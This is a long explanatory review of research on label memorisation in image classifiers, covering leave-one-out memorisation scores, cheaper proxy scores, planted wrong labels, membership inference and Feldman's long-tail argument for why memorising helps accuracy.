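If a memorisation score describes an individual picture, a second set of networks should give that picture roughly the same score. Feldman and Zhang trained two independent sets of 2,000 ResNet-50s on subsets of CIFAR-100. For a range of thresholds, they listed the pictures that each set scored above the threshold, then divided the number of pictures on both lists by the number on at least one. The lists agreed closely except near a threshold of 1, where few pictures qualify and a tiny change in a score can add or remove one. Estimates of how much a training picture influences a test picture were less stable. Two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs of training and test pictures with strong influence, and about 82% of each list was also in the other.

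They then compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet. The four architectures memorised largely the same pictures, and the scores differed more when the architectures differed more in accuracy. This makes sense because the second term of the score is an accuracy on held-out pictures.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, found similar agreement using only the second term, averaged over several subset sizes. They ranked each CIFAR-10 picture by how often networks trained without it classified it correctly. The ranking from Inception had a correlation above 0.91 with the rankings from ResNet-18, VGG-11 and VGG-16. All four are convolutional networks, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that they may agree because they are not very different.

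The scores of many pictures can change a lot even when the correlation across all 50,000 is high. Lukasik and colleagues estimated scores for ResNets with 8 to 110 layers, using 400 subsets for each size. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Training accuracy at first grew faster than accuracy on held-out pictures, but once it reached about 100%, only held-out accuracy could still rise, so the gap narrowed. On ImageNet, where their networks never reached 100% training accuracy, the average score kept rising with size.

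The scores of individual pictures changed with depth in different ways. When Lukasik and colleagues ignored changes smaller than 0.1, about 40% of the CIFAR-100 pictures kept roughly the same score at every depth. Scores rose with depth for about 30% of the pictures, fell for 10%, and rose and then fell for 19%. Some of this movement is probably noise, since using 400 networks leaves an error of up to about 0.05 in each score, and each picture's score has seven chances to change. But noise alone would not explain why the pictures with rising scores are often mislabelled or contain more than one object, such as a "sunflower" with a bee on it. For such a picture, a better network trained without it may predict "bee" more consistently, which lowers the second term and raises the score.

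Agreement also depends on averaging over enough runs. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, studied related scores for how hard an example is, most of which can be computed from ordinary training runs. They ranked the pictures in CIFAR-10 twice by each score, averaging over a separate set of five runs each time. Between the two rankings, the median picture moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3 to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. They could also reliably tell a ResNet from a VGG network using the scores of only eight well-chosen pictures.

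### What the score describes and what it misses

The score describes a training procedure rather than a single network. A score of 0.5 does not mean that any network half-memorised the picture. Nor can the score show whether a particular network would have classified the picture correctly without training on it, because that network has no counterpart trained without the picture. Changing the procedure changes the score even when the data and architecture stay the same. Lukasik and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger network's outputs instead of the labels. This lowered the average score, because accuracy fell on the training pictures and rose on held-out pictures. The 2020 CIFAR-100 scores therefore describe ResNet-50s trained by one particular procedure, and a 2026 study that uses them for a different network assumes that the network's own scores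 would be similar.

Feldman and Zhang's published scores describe networks trained on 35,000 pictures, not the full 50,000. These networks averaged 72.3% on the CIFAR-100 test set, while the same architecture trained on the full set reached 75.9%. If training accuracy is close to 100% in both cases, the average score is about 0.28 for the subsets and 0.24 for the full set, so the published scores are on average a little too high for a network trained on all the pictures.

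Memorisation scores do not fall for every picture as the dataset grows. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and measured how often they classified each held-out picture correctly. The networks got typical pictures right even with small subsets, and most others more often as the subsets grew. Accuracy on the worst-ranked pictures stayed low even at 90%, sometimes below chance. More data strengthened the general pattern the networks learned, and for an ambiguous picture that pattern led to the wrong class. The scores of such pictures can be higher with the full dataset than with 70% of it.

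The leave-one-out score can miss memorisation when the training set contains near-duplicates. Suppose it contained two almost identical shots of the blurred bee, both labelled "bee". Networks trained without one would still classify it correctly because they had seen the other, so both would score about 0, even though nothing else in the dataset supports the label. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* raises this objection and concludes that the score really measures how well networks generalise to a picture from the rest of the data, or how unusual the picture is.

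Training on random subsets reduces the problem for pairs of near-identical examples. When one is missing from a 70% subset, the other is missing too about 30% of the time. If networks classify both correctly when trained on at least one of them, and neither correctly otherwise, each example scores about 0.3, instead of the 0 it would score if it alone were left out. With three near-identical examples, the other two are both missing only 9% of the time, and the score drops to 0.09. The published estimates may therefore reveal some memorised pairs that the exact definition would miss, but few larger groups.

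The same paper compares the score with its own measure, how often the added outputs correctly predict a CIFAR-100 picture's random label, averaged over 50 trainings. The two had a correlation of only 0.08. Noise cannot explain this, because repeated estimates of the random-label measure correlated at about 0.9 with each other. More likely, the two measure different things. A network may retain enough detail about a picture of an ordinary bee to distinguish it from the 49,999 others, and so predict its random label, even though the class label follows easily from the other bees. A low memorisation score is therefore evidence only that the network did not need to memorise the class label, and the network may still have stored a good deal about the picture.

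A high score is also ambiguous, because a rare but correctly labelled bee and a fly wrongly labelled "bee" can both score close to 1. In both cases, a network trained on the rest of the data does not predict the label. Li and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat such cases alike, although learning the rare bee may help a network classify similar bees, while learning the mislabelled fly teaches it nothing useful.

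### Removing only the hardest examples

Even a few hundred trainings can be too many for a study in which memorisation is one question among several. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) used an approximation that needs much less computation. The study compared networks trained to detect prostate tumours in two kinds of image of the same tissue: colour images of stained sections and ten-channel infrared images. The infrared images contain more chemical information, but the networks trained on them were less accurate on new patients (76.4%) than those trained on the colour images (83.9%). Part of the study examined whether the two kinds of network overfit in different ways.

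They divided 9,639 image tiles by patient into training and test sets, in 15 different random splits. In each training set they ranked the tiles by hardness, averaging seven measures such as how late in training the network learns a tile and how often it forgets it again. They removed the hardest 5%, roughly 340 tiles, and trained again without them. Their estimate of memorisation is the drop in accuracy on those tiles:

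MT = accuracy on the hard tiles when trained with them − accuracy on the hard tiles when trained without them

The drop was 4.9 percentage points larger for stained images than for infrared ones, so Oh and colleagues conclude that the networks trained on stained images memorise more. The method needs only two training runs per split, but it gives one average for each kind of image and no scores for individual tiles.

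The method assumes that the other 95% of tiles either have almost no memorised labels or have about the same amount in both kinds of image. But even small scores on these easier tiles could add up to more than the scores on the hardest 5%. If the easier tiles averaged 0.05, they would contribute 0.0475 to the overall average score, nearly twice the 0.025 that the hardest 5% would contribute with an average of 0.5.

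A tile that a network never fits has a memorisation score of about 0, however hard it is, so the hardest tiles are not necessarily the memorised ones. Oh and colleagues stopped training before the networks fitted everything, and accuracy on the hard tiles stayed low even when the networks had trained on them.

Removing the tiles together also changes what the comparison measures. If several hard tiles show the same rare kind of tumour, removing them all takes away a pattern the network could have learned from the others, and the resulting drop looks like memorisation. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they combined seven measures of hardness partly to avoid selecting a single subgroup.

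The result also seems to conflict with Feldman's theorem. The train-test gap was 11.2 points for infrared images and 6.2 for stained ones, which would imply more memorisation in the infrared networks. But the theorem applies only when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and here the test tiles came from different patients. When one tile is left out, the network still trains on other tiles from the same patient, so a pattern peculiar to that patient can help it classify the missing tile but fail on the test set. That would widen the gap without raising any tile's memorisation score. It also fits the explanation Oh and colleagues prefer, that the infrared networks rely more on misleading patterns shared by many training tiles.

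## How are wrong labels and cheaper scores used to find memorised examples?

Estimating memorisation scores takes thousands of trained networks. Researchers can avoid most of that training by deliberately giving some examples wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. They can also use a proxy score, which takes less computation and should rank the examples in roughly the same order.

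### Planted wrong labels

Suppose a researcher relabels a clear photograph of a fly as "teapot" before training. Nothing else in the data supports that label, so the second term of the photograph's memorisation score is close to 0 without anyone having to measure it. The usual procedure is short:

1. Pick a small share of the training examples at random, often 10%, and change each label to a different class chosen at random.
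2. Keep a list of the changed examples and their original labels.
3. Train as usual.
4. After each pass, record how often the network outputs the planted label for these examples, and how often the original one.

A network that has learned only general patterns mostly outputs the original class. As it memorises, the planted label takes over.

A network that makes ordinary mistakes will sometimes match a planted label by chance, so a few matches do not prove memorisation. If it misclassifies 18% of flies and spreads its errors evenly over nine other classes, it will match 2% of the planted labels without having memorised any. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) deals with this by measuring how strongly predictions depend on the given labels among examples of the same true class. That dependence is zero if the planted labels have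 no effect on the network's predictions, however many mistakes it makes.

Planted labels are also a good way to test methods meant to reduce memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* uses its extra outputs to compute a penalty that discourages a network from keeping the information needed to predict random labels. With 10% of ImageNet's labels changed, a stronger penalty lowered training accuracy on the changed examples and left it high on the others, as expected if the penalty reduces memorisation.

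### Where in a network the wrong labels are stored

In 2021, Baldock and colleagues introduced a proxy for memorisation called prediction depth. An example's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which its nearest neighbours, judged by that layer's outputs, correctly predict its label. Computing it needs one trained network and a neighbour search at every layer, and uses the labels of both the example and its neighbours. Mislabelled examples had a high prediction depth, which is partly why many researchers believed that networks memorise in their last few layers.

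Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested the belief more directly. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and trained two ResNets and a vision transformer for 50 passes through the data. First they looked at the gradients, the weight changes computed from each group of examples. The wrongly labelled examples contributed about as much to the gradient in each layer as all the correctly labelled ones together, and no layer stood out. The two groups' gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions for most of the time the network was memorising.

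A large gradient shows that an example affected a layer, but not that the layer stores the example's label. So Maini and colleagues also reset one layer at a time to its untrained weights and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled examples. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the planted wrong labels, even though the reset layer was retrained without those examples. The other layers must therefore have held the information needed to produce those labels. If the network does not recover the wrong labels, that does not prove the layer stored them, because the retrained layer may have settled on weights that do not suit the rest of the network.

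They then tested individual channels, each of which is the output of one filter in a convolutional network. For each of 1,000 wrongly labelled and 1,000 correctly labelled examples, they switched off the most important channel, then the next, until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 channels on average for a wrong label and 15.7 for a correct one, and the channels were scattered over many layers. Part of the difference could arise because networks are less sure of wrong labels, so any damage changes those predictions sooner. But switching off the channels for a wrong label also did less harm to the other training examples, which suggests that those channels were fairly specific to the wrongly labelled example.

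Finally, Maini and colleagues tried to choose the location themselves. In their "example-tied dropout", some channels are always on, while others switch on only when a particular training example is in the batch. After training, they switched off all the example-specific channels:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | All channels on | Example-specific channels off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled training examples | 99.3% | 3.1% |
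| Correctly labelled training examples | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test set | 79.3% | 82.7% |

An ordinary dropout network with the same share of active channels still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels. The result shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen channels, though a normally trained network may not confine it this way. The network also stopped predicting the original label for some pictures whose labels had not been deliberately changed. Most of these pictures were mislabelled in the original dataset, ambiguous or unusual, so the channels had stored their labels too.

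*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) still holds the older view that later layers overfit wrong labels more, because gradients shrink on their way back to the early layers. It searches for label errors in the features of intermediate layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the final layer, and their results also seem to support this view, but the method failed on their ResNet-18, the network most like those of Maini and colleagues. Whether the view holds therefore probably depends on the architecture.

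### Scores from repeated and single training runs

Planted labels reveal nothing about examples that the experimenter left alone. For those, the most careful alternative to the memorisation score is Jiang and colleagues' average of its second term, which they call the consistency score:

C(x, y) = average over n of Pr[ h(x) = y | h trained on n examples that do not include (x, y) ]

A low value means that a network would probably have to memorise the label y, which the formula compares with the network's prediction. Computing the score takes a lot of compute. CIFAR-10 required 18,000 networks, and for ImageNet Jiang and colleagues had enough compute for only one subset size. They used the score mainly as a standard for judging scores that need less compute.

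The most obvious score that takes little compute measures whether similar pictures have the same label. Jiang and colleagues added up each picture's similarity to all the others, counting pictures of its own class as positive and the rest as negative. This score was nearly useless when computed on raw pixels, where its rank correlation with the consistency score was about 0.1. It did much better on the representations inside a trained network, but a version that ignored the labels still did poorly.

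Scores based on how predictions change during training worked best. This invented record shows three pictures, all labelled "bee", over six passes through the training data. A prediction counts as correct when the probability of "bee" is above 0.5.

| Picture | Probability of "bee", passes 1 to 6 | First correct | Correct for good | Times forgotten | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bee | 0.30, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
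| Blurred bee | 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6.8 |
| Fly | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.90 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11.4 |

All these columns depend on the label, because they track only the probability of "bee". Correcting the fly's label would change its whole row.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts forgetting events, which are the times a network misclassifies an example that it got right the previous time. The count uses predictions that training makes anyway. In CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training examples were learned and never forgotten in any of five runs, compared with 91.7% in MNIST. Counts from two single runs had a correlation of 0.89, and totals from two sets of five runs had a correlation of 0.98. After Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, none of the changed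 examples was learned and then kept to the end of training. A weakness of the count is that an example the network never learns has no forgetting events. Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as the most forgotten, although these examples would have memorisation scores of about 0.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* records an example's **learning time**, the training step from which the network classifies it correctly until the end of training (the "correct for good" column above). This also needs only one run. On CIFAR-100, learning time agreed strongly with Feldman and Zhang's estimates, with a Pearson correlation of 0.81 (how close the relation is to a straight line) and a Spearman correlation of 0.83 (how closely the rankings match).

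The study also computed leave-one-out scores directly for 150 CIFAR-100 pictures. The Feldman-Zhang estimates correlated with these scores at 0.76 (Pearson) and 0.71 (Spearman), but the proxies that need less computation did much worse. The study argues that learning time is a reasonable substitute because it tracks the estimates and the estimates track the direct scores. This does not quite follow, because even if both Pearson correlations came from the same pictures, the correlation between learning time and the direct scores could be as low as 0.23. But each direct score compared only one network trained with the picture and one trained without it, so some of the disagreement is surely noise in the direct scores.

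*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) scores each example by its cumulative loss, the sum of its loss over the whole of training. Training already computes this loss from the label, so the score adds almost no computation. A single lucky or unlucky pass affects the sum less than it affects a learning time. Jiang and colleagues had earlier used a similar score, the average probability on the label so far, and found a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score on CIFAR-10.

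In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measure loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the pixels change slightly, averaged over the passes of training. Curvature is high where a network fits a label for one exact picture but not for slightly altered versions of it. The measure depends on the label because the loss is calculated from it. Curvature needs about 14 times as much computation as cumulative loss. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves an upper bound on memorisation in terms of curvature and some privacy parameters. Such a bound can rule out strong memorisation where curvature is low, but high curvature does not prove it. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the idea to image generators.

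The newest score in this family adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues) reports that it is about 140 times faster than curvature and 10 times faster than cumulative loss, partly because training is stopped early.

### How well the cheap scores track memorisation

The 2025 paper on cumulative loss compared several proxies with Feldman and Zhang's published scores, using the same architectures. These are the Pearson correlations:

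| Proxy | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Loss sensitivity (size of the pixel gradient) | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting events | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

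Cumulative loss correlates most strongly with memorisation in every column. Forgetting events correlate fairly well with memorisation on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all across ImageNet as a whole. Correlations are bound to drop among the most memorised examples because their scores are all similarly high. Still, a proxy with a correlation of 0.21 can't rank these examples reliably, and they are often the ones researchers care about.

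Papers in this area often report cosine similarity instead, which makes the agreement look much stronger. For the top 5,000 CIFAR-100 examples, curvature has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the memorisation scores but a Pearson correlation of 0.16. Two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the examples quite differently.

The proxies are far better at finding planted wrong labels. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 10% of CIFAR-10 labels changed, Ravikumar and colleagues report 0.987 for cumulative loss and 0.982 for curvature. Learning time, measured as the first pass on which the network's prediction matches an example's label, scored 0.495, no better than guessing. Maini and colleagues report 0.87 for learning time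 on the same dataset with the same amount of noise, and 0.89 for their own count of channels. The two papers may define learning time differently. A network's predictions change often early in training, so it can match a wrong label once by chance. A score based on when the predictions start to match consistently would avoid this problem.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether the model was trained on a given example. The simplest version guesses "yes" when the loss on the example and its label is low. But *The Tail Tells All* (2025) points out that generalisation can also produce a low loss. The strongest attacks probably use reference models to distinguish generalisation from memorisation.

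The best-known of these is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains tens to hundreds of networks, some with the example and some without it, and records each network's loss on the example. The attacker then checks which group's losses are more similar to the target model's loss. This is close to a leave-one-out comparison, but its result applies to one particular network.

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared seven attacks with memorisation scores on CIFAR-100. Of the seven, Li and colleagues identify LiRA and two attacks that adjust the loss for an example's difficulty as the ones that capture the effect of including or leaving out an example. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) note that even two strong and similar attacks, LiRA and Attack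 R, only partially agree on which examples are most exposed.

The same paper offers a substitute that takes almost no extra compute, the spread of an example's loss over training, measured from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Of the 1% of CIFAR-10 examples with the widest spread, LiRA could identify 61% with few false alarms.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, need only the finished model. They start from linear regression, where they can calculate how much higher the expected loss on an example is when training leaves it out:

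expected gap ≈ 2ε²h / (n − p)

n is the number of training examples and p is the number of input features. The leverage h measures how unusual the example's features are, and ε is the difference between its label and what the true relationship would predict. Only ε uses the label. If either h or ε is close to zero, so is the gap. An example with unusual features but a predictable label therefore has a fairly small gap, and so does one with ordinary features and a slightly wrong label.

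For deep networks, Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the last layer, which is linear. Their score identified the examples most exposed to LiRA better than the loss or gradient size did. They suggest using it as a first filter, but not to choose which examples to delete, because deleting the most exposed examples tends to expose others.

### Scores that respond to the wrong thing

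Some companies want to use memorisation scores to price training data, on the theory that an example with a high score contributes something the rest of the data lacks. That gives sellers a reason to inflate the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) showed that a seller can do this by altering the images, without knowing which scoring method the buyer uses. The attack worked on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and against proxies based on curvature, learning speed and membership inference. The paper also proved that a training method can't be both very accurate and immune to such manipulation unless it limits how much any single example can change the result. A high score is therefore poor evidence of value when whoever supplied the data benefits from it.

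A score can also mislead when the data has not been tampered with. The Waterbirds dataset contains landbirds, mostly on land backgrounds, and waterbirds, mostly on water. Networks learn the background first because it is simpler. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that ordinary difficulty scores then mostly reflect the background, so a typical landbird can be scored as hard because it is pictured against water.

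Fazla and Hashemi address this by computing cumulative loss twice. They train a first network, giving extra weight to the pictures it already classifies easily, so that it comes to rely on the background. They then freeze it and train a second network on top of its predictions, which pushes the second network towards what the background does not explain, namely the bird. This gives each picture one score for its background and one for its bird. The method needs labels for the birds but not for the backgrounds. They used the two scores to select 10% of the training data, and a standard network trained on that selection improved by 11.33% on the group of pictures where it did worst.

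### Wrong, ambiguous or rare?

Jiang and colleagues found three kinds of picture among the CIFAR images with the lowest consistency scores. A threshold on the score cannot separate these kinds. Some pictures appeared to be mislabelled. Others were ambiguous, either hard to make out or easily confused with another class. The rest had correct labels but showed an unusual form of the class, such as a "forest" on fire or a "bottle" lying on its side.

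Planted labels can't settle the question either, because they supply only one kind of known example, probably the easiest to detect. A random label is usually absurd, while people tend to confuse classes that look alike. Ravikumar and colleagues found duplicates with conflicting labels, such as "crab" and "spider", among the 32 CIFAR-100 pictures with the highest cumulative loss. An AUC of 0.987 on random flips is weak evidence of how well a score would separate a mistake like that from an unusual but correctly labelled crab.

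Predictions from networks that did not train on a picture help somewhat in identifying wrong labels. If a picture of a fly is labelled "bee", nearly all of these networks will predict "fly". But they may agree just as strongly on "bee" for a picture of a bee on a sunflower that is labelled "sunflower", which is a defensible label. Someone therefore has to look at the picture to tell whether the label is wrong.

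One can test a whole group of suspect pictures by removing them and training again. Jiang and colleagues did this with SVHN, deleting the examples with the lowest consistency scores first. Test accuracy rose at the start, when most of the deleted examples were mislabelled. It fell after about 10,000 deletions, because they were then removing rare digits with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer labelling mistakes, deleting the lowest-scoring examples was no better than deleting examples at random.

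## Does memorising labels help or harm accuracy on new data?

Memorising a label can raise accuracy if new data includes similar examples and nothing else in the training set predicts the label. It can lower accuracy if the label is wrong, or if the network could have learned a pattern that predicts it. Jiang and colleagues saw both effects when they deleted examples from SVHN. Accuracy rose when they removed mislabelled digits, then fell when they went on to remove rare ones. Feldman's 2019 explanation of memorisation starts from the difficulty of telling rare examples from mislabelled ones.

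### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many small groups. A class of bird pictures, for example, may include different species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, so many will appear only once in a training set of n examples. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising the label of its one example should correct the network's predictions for the whole group and lower the error on new data by roughly 1/n. If the group is far rarer, memorising the label barely lowers the error. The training set contains one example in both cases, so it doesn't show how common the group is.

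In a small example adapted from one of Feldman's, there are two possible labels and a coin toss decides each group's label, so knowing one group's label doesn't help predict another's. Half of all data comes from 500 uncommon groups and half from 500,000 very rare ones. The training set has 1,000 examples. A network that has not memorised a group's label can only guess it, and will be right half the time.

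| | Uncommon groups | Very rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of all data, per group | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Groups that appear exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
| Accuracy gained by memorising one label | 0.05 points | 0.00005 points |
| Accuracy gained by memorising all of them | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

A network that memorises all 684 of these labels has an error of about 34% on new data, compared with about 43% for a network that memorises none of them. An error of 34% is the best possible, because groups missing from the training set make up 68% of the data. Anyone who knew which groups were uncommon could skip the other 500 or so labels and add only 0.025 points to the error, but the training set does not contain that information. The best policy is therefore to memorise all 684 labels, including the roughly 500 that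 are nearly useless.

By the same reasoning, memorising can still help when some labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, memorising will correct the predictions for about 166 of the 184 uncommon groups and spoil them for the other 18. The gain shrinks from 9.2 points to 7.4, and disappears only when a label is as likely to be wrong as right. This applies only to examples alone in their group. When a mislabelled bee has many similar bees around it, the network can learn the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

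Feldman's theorem puts a general price on not memorising:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the network gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group, and τ is the average frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. In the case above, τ is about 0.27/1,000, because 184 of the 684 groups have a frequency of 1/1,000 and the rest add almost nothing to the average. Feldman also calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are alone in their group. For ten equally common classes, a network that fails to fit those lone examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the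 optimum of roughly 15%.

The accuracy lost by not memorising depends on there being enough groups with frequencies near 1/n. Without them, τ is negligible even if the dataset is full of once-seen examples. This is another reason the classical bounds are a poor guide here. They must hold for every possible set of frequencies, including those where all the once-seen examples are nearly useless, so anyone who used such a bound to decide how much to memorise would memorise none of these examples.

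The exact same photograph almost never turns up again, so memorising the blurred bee's label can help only if it also changes the network's answer for similar blurred bees. Feldman proves that this further assumption holds for some linear classifiers and expects it to hold for deep networks, but Li and colleagues consider it unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. Useful and useless examples may also be easier to tell apart in practice than in the theoretical model. *APEX* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which unusual but correctly labelled examples behaved differently from noisy ones during training. If a training procedure could use that difference reliably, there would be less reason to memorise both.

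### Removing the memorised examples

Early support for the theory came from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the result and so prevents a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a 2017 study in which models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN with private training, while the same models reached 99.2% and 92.8% without it. But private training also adds noise, which could explain some of the loss.

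Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly in 2020, using their memorisation scores. They removed the highly memorised pictures, trained again and measured the drop in test accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the roughly 32% of training pictures that score at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6, probably because most randomly chosen pictures are easy ones that the network can do without. The memorised pictures therefore contributed more to test accuracy than the average picture did, even though they included outliers and wrong labels.

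The 0.8-point difference is modest, and it does not isolate the effect of memorising labels, because deleting a picture also removes whatever general features the network would have learned from it. Deleting a third of the training set at once may also remove every example of some rare groups, including groups with several examples from which the network could have learned a pattern.

The theory also predicts that if a memorised picture is the only example of its group, removing it from the training set should lower accuracy on the few test pictures from that group and on almost nothing else. Feldman and Zhang looked for high-influence pairs of one training picture and one test picture from the same class. The training picture had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and training on it had to raise the probability of a correct answer on the test picture by at least 0.15.

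| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test pictures in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures that depend on only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test pictures depend on a single training picture, as the theory predicts. MNIST has very few such pairs, as expected for the easiest dataset.

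Feldman and Zhang then trained 100 networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures and 100 without the training pictures in the pairs, which numbered at most 1,015. Without them, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test pictures, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so removing the training pictures barely affected accuracy on the rest of the test set. The result is much stronger evidence than the one from ImageNet, because losing general features would have lowered accuracy more widely.

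Some of the benefit comes from how the datasets were built. When the influence is above 0.4, the training and test pictures are nearly always near-duplicates or come from the same series of photographs, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates across its training and test sets. A network that has memorised one copy gets the other right, which raises its test score but would help little on really new photographs. More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and there the pictures usually look very similar without coming from the same series. The near-duplicates still account for a disproportionate share of the lost accuracy because their influences are the largest. The 2.54 points therefore probably overestimate how much memorisation helps accuracy outside the benchmark.

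If rare groups benefit most from memorisation, limiting it should hurt them most. Feldman and Zhang warn that compressing a network or training it privately will disproportionately hurt under-represented groups. Memorising a rare example might also help beyond its own group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

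### When memorising replaces learning

In Feldman's model, a classifier must memorise a once-seen label because nothing else predicts it. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the label can also be predicted from a spurious feature, one that predicts it in the training data but not in general. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels, where the spurious feature is the background. In training, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, but in the test set each animal appears equally often on both.

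They reduced each picture to a few numbers: one for the animal, one for the background, and the rest random noise that differs from picture to picture. They made the background number larger so that the classifier would learn it first. A linear classifier trained without the noise numbers starts by using the background, which gets 90% of the pictures right. The cows on sand and camels on grass keep the loss high until the classifier switches to the animal, and it then does well on the test set too.

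With the noise numbers included, the classifier can fit each cow on sand by that picture's particular noise. The loss falls to nearly zero before the classifier has learned much about the animals, leaving almost no error to correct. Bayat and colleagues proved that, for large training sets and under certain conditions on the noise, both classifiers fit the training data perfectly. The one trained without the noise numbers is right on nearly all new pictures, but the one trained with them predicts from the background alone, which is no better than guessing on the balanced test set.

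A picture of a cow on sand would get a high memorisation score in the second classifier, because a classifier trained without that picture would label it "camel". A rare but useful picture of a bee gets a high score too, so we cannot tell from the score whether memorising was the best option available or replaced a pattern the network could have learned. The harm also depends on how much the backgrounds differ between the training set and the new pictures. If the new pictures had the same 90% mix as the training set, the second classifier would get about 90% of them right.

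Something similar happens with real photographs in the Waterbirds dataset. Bayat and colleagues estimated memorisation with an approximation called TRAK and found higher scores for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water. They then changed the training loss so that a picture counted for more if networks that had not trained on it got it wrong, and for less if they got it right. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 66.4% to 88.1% without using any information about backgrounds. The memorisation scores also fell and became more even between groups.

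This does not prove that reducing memorisation caused the improvement. The new loss gives more weight to birds on unusual backgrounds, so the network may have learned to recognise the birds, which would have made memorising the exceptions unnecessary. An earlier method that uses the same held-out networks also reached 88.1%.

Label noise can reduce accuracy on new data even without a spurious feature, but how much depends on how the network fits the noise. In another experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained a model to fit a curve to noisy points, after giving each point its own random inputs. When these inputs were small, the model learned the true curve and used the random inputs to fit the noise, so its predictions for new points stayed accurate. When they were ten times larger, the model relied on them too much and learned the curve only partly. Without them, the model could fit the noise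 only by bending the curve, which ruined its predictions between the training points.

In benign overfitting, a model fits wrong labels without losing much accuracy on new data. Standard image networks seem to fall short of this, since Arpit and colleagues saw held-out accuracy decline as networks fitted the wrong labels.

### Suppressing memorisation during training

Researchers can also keep the full training set and use regularisation to discourage the network from memorising it. Arpit and colleagues concluded from their results with this approach that memorisation was unnecessary. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularised networks still fitted their true training labels almost perfectly, so they must have memorised some of them.

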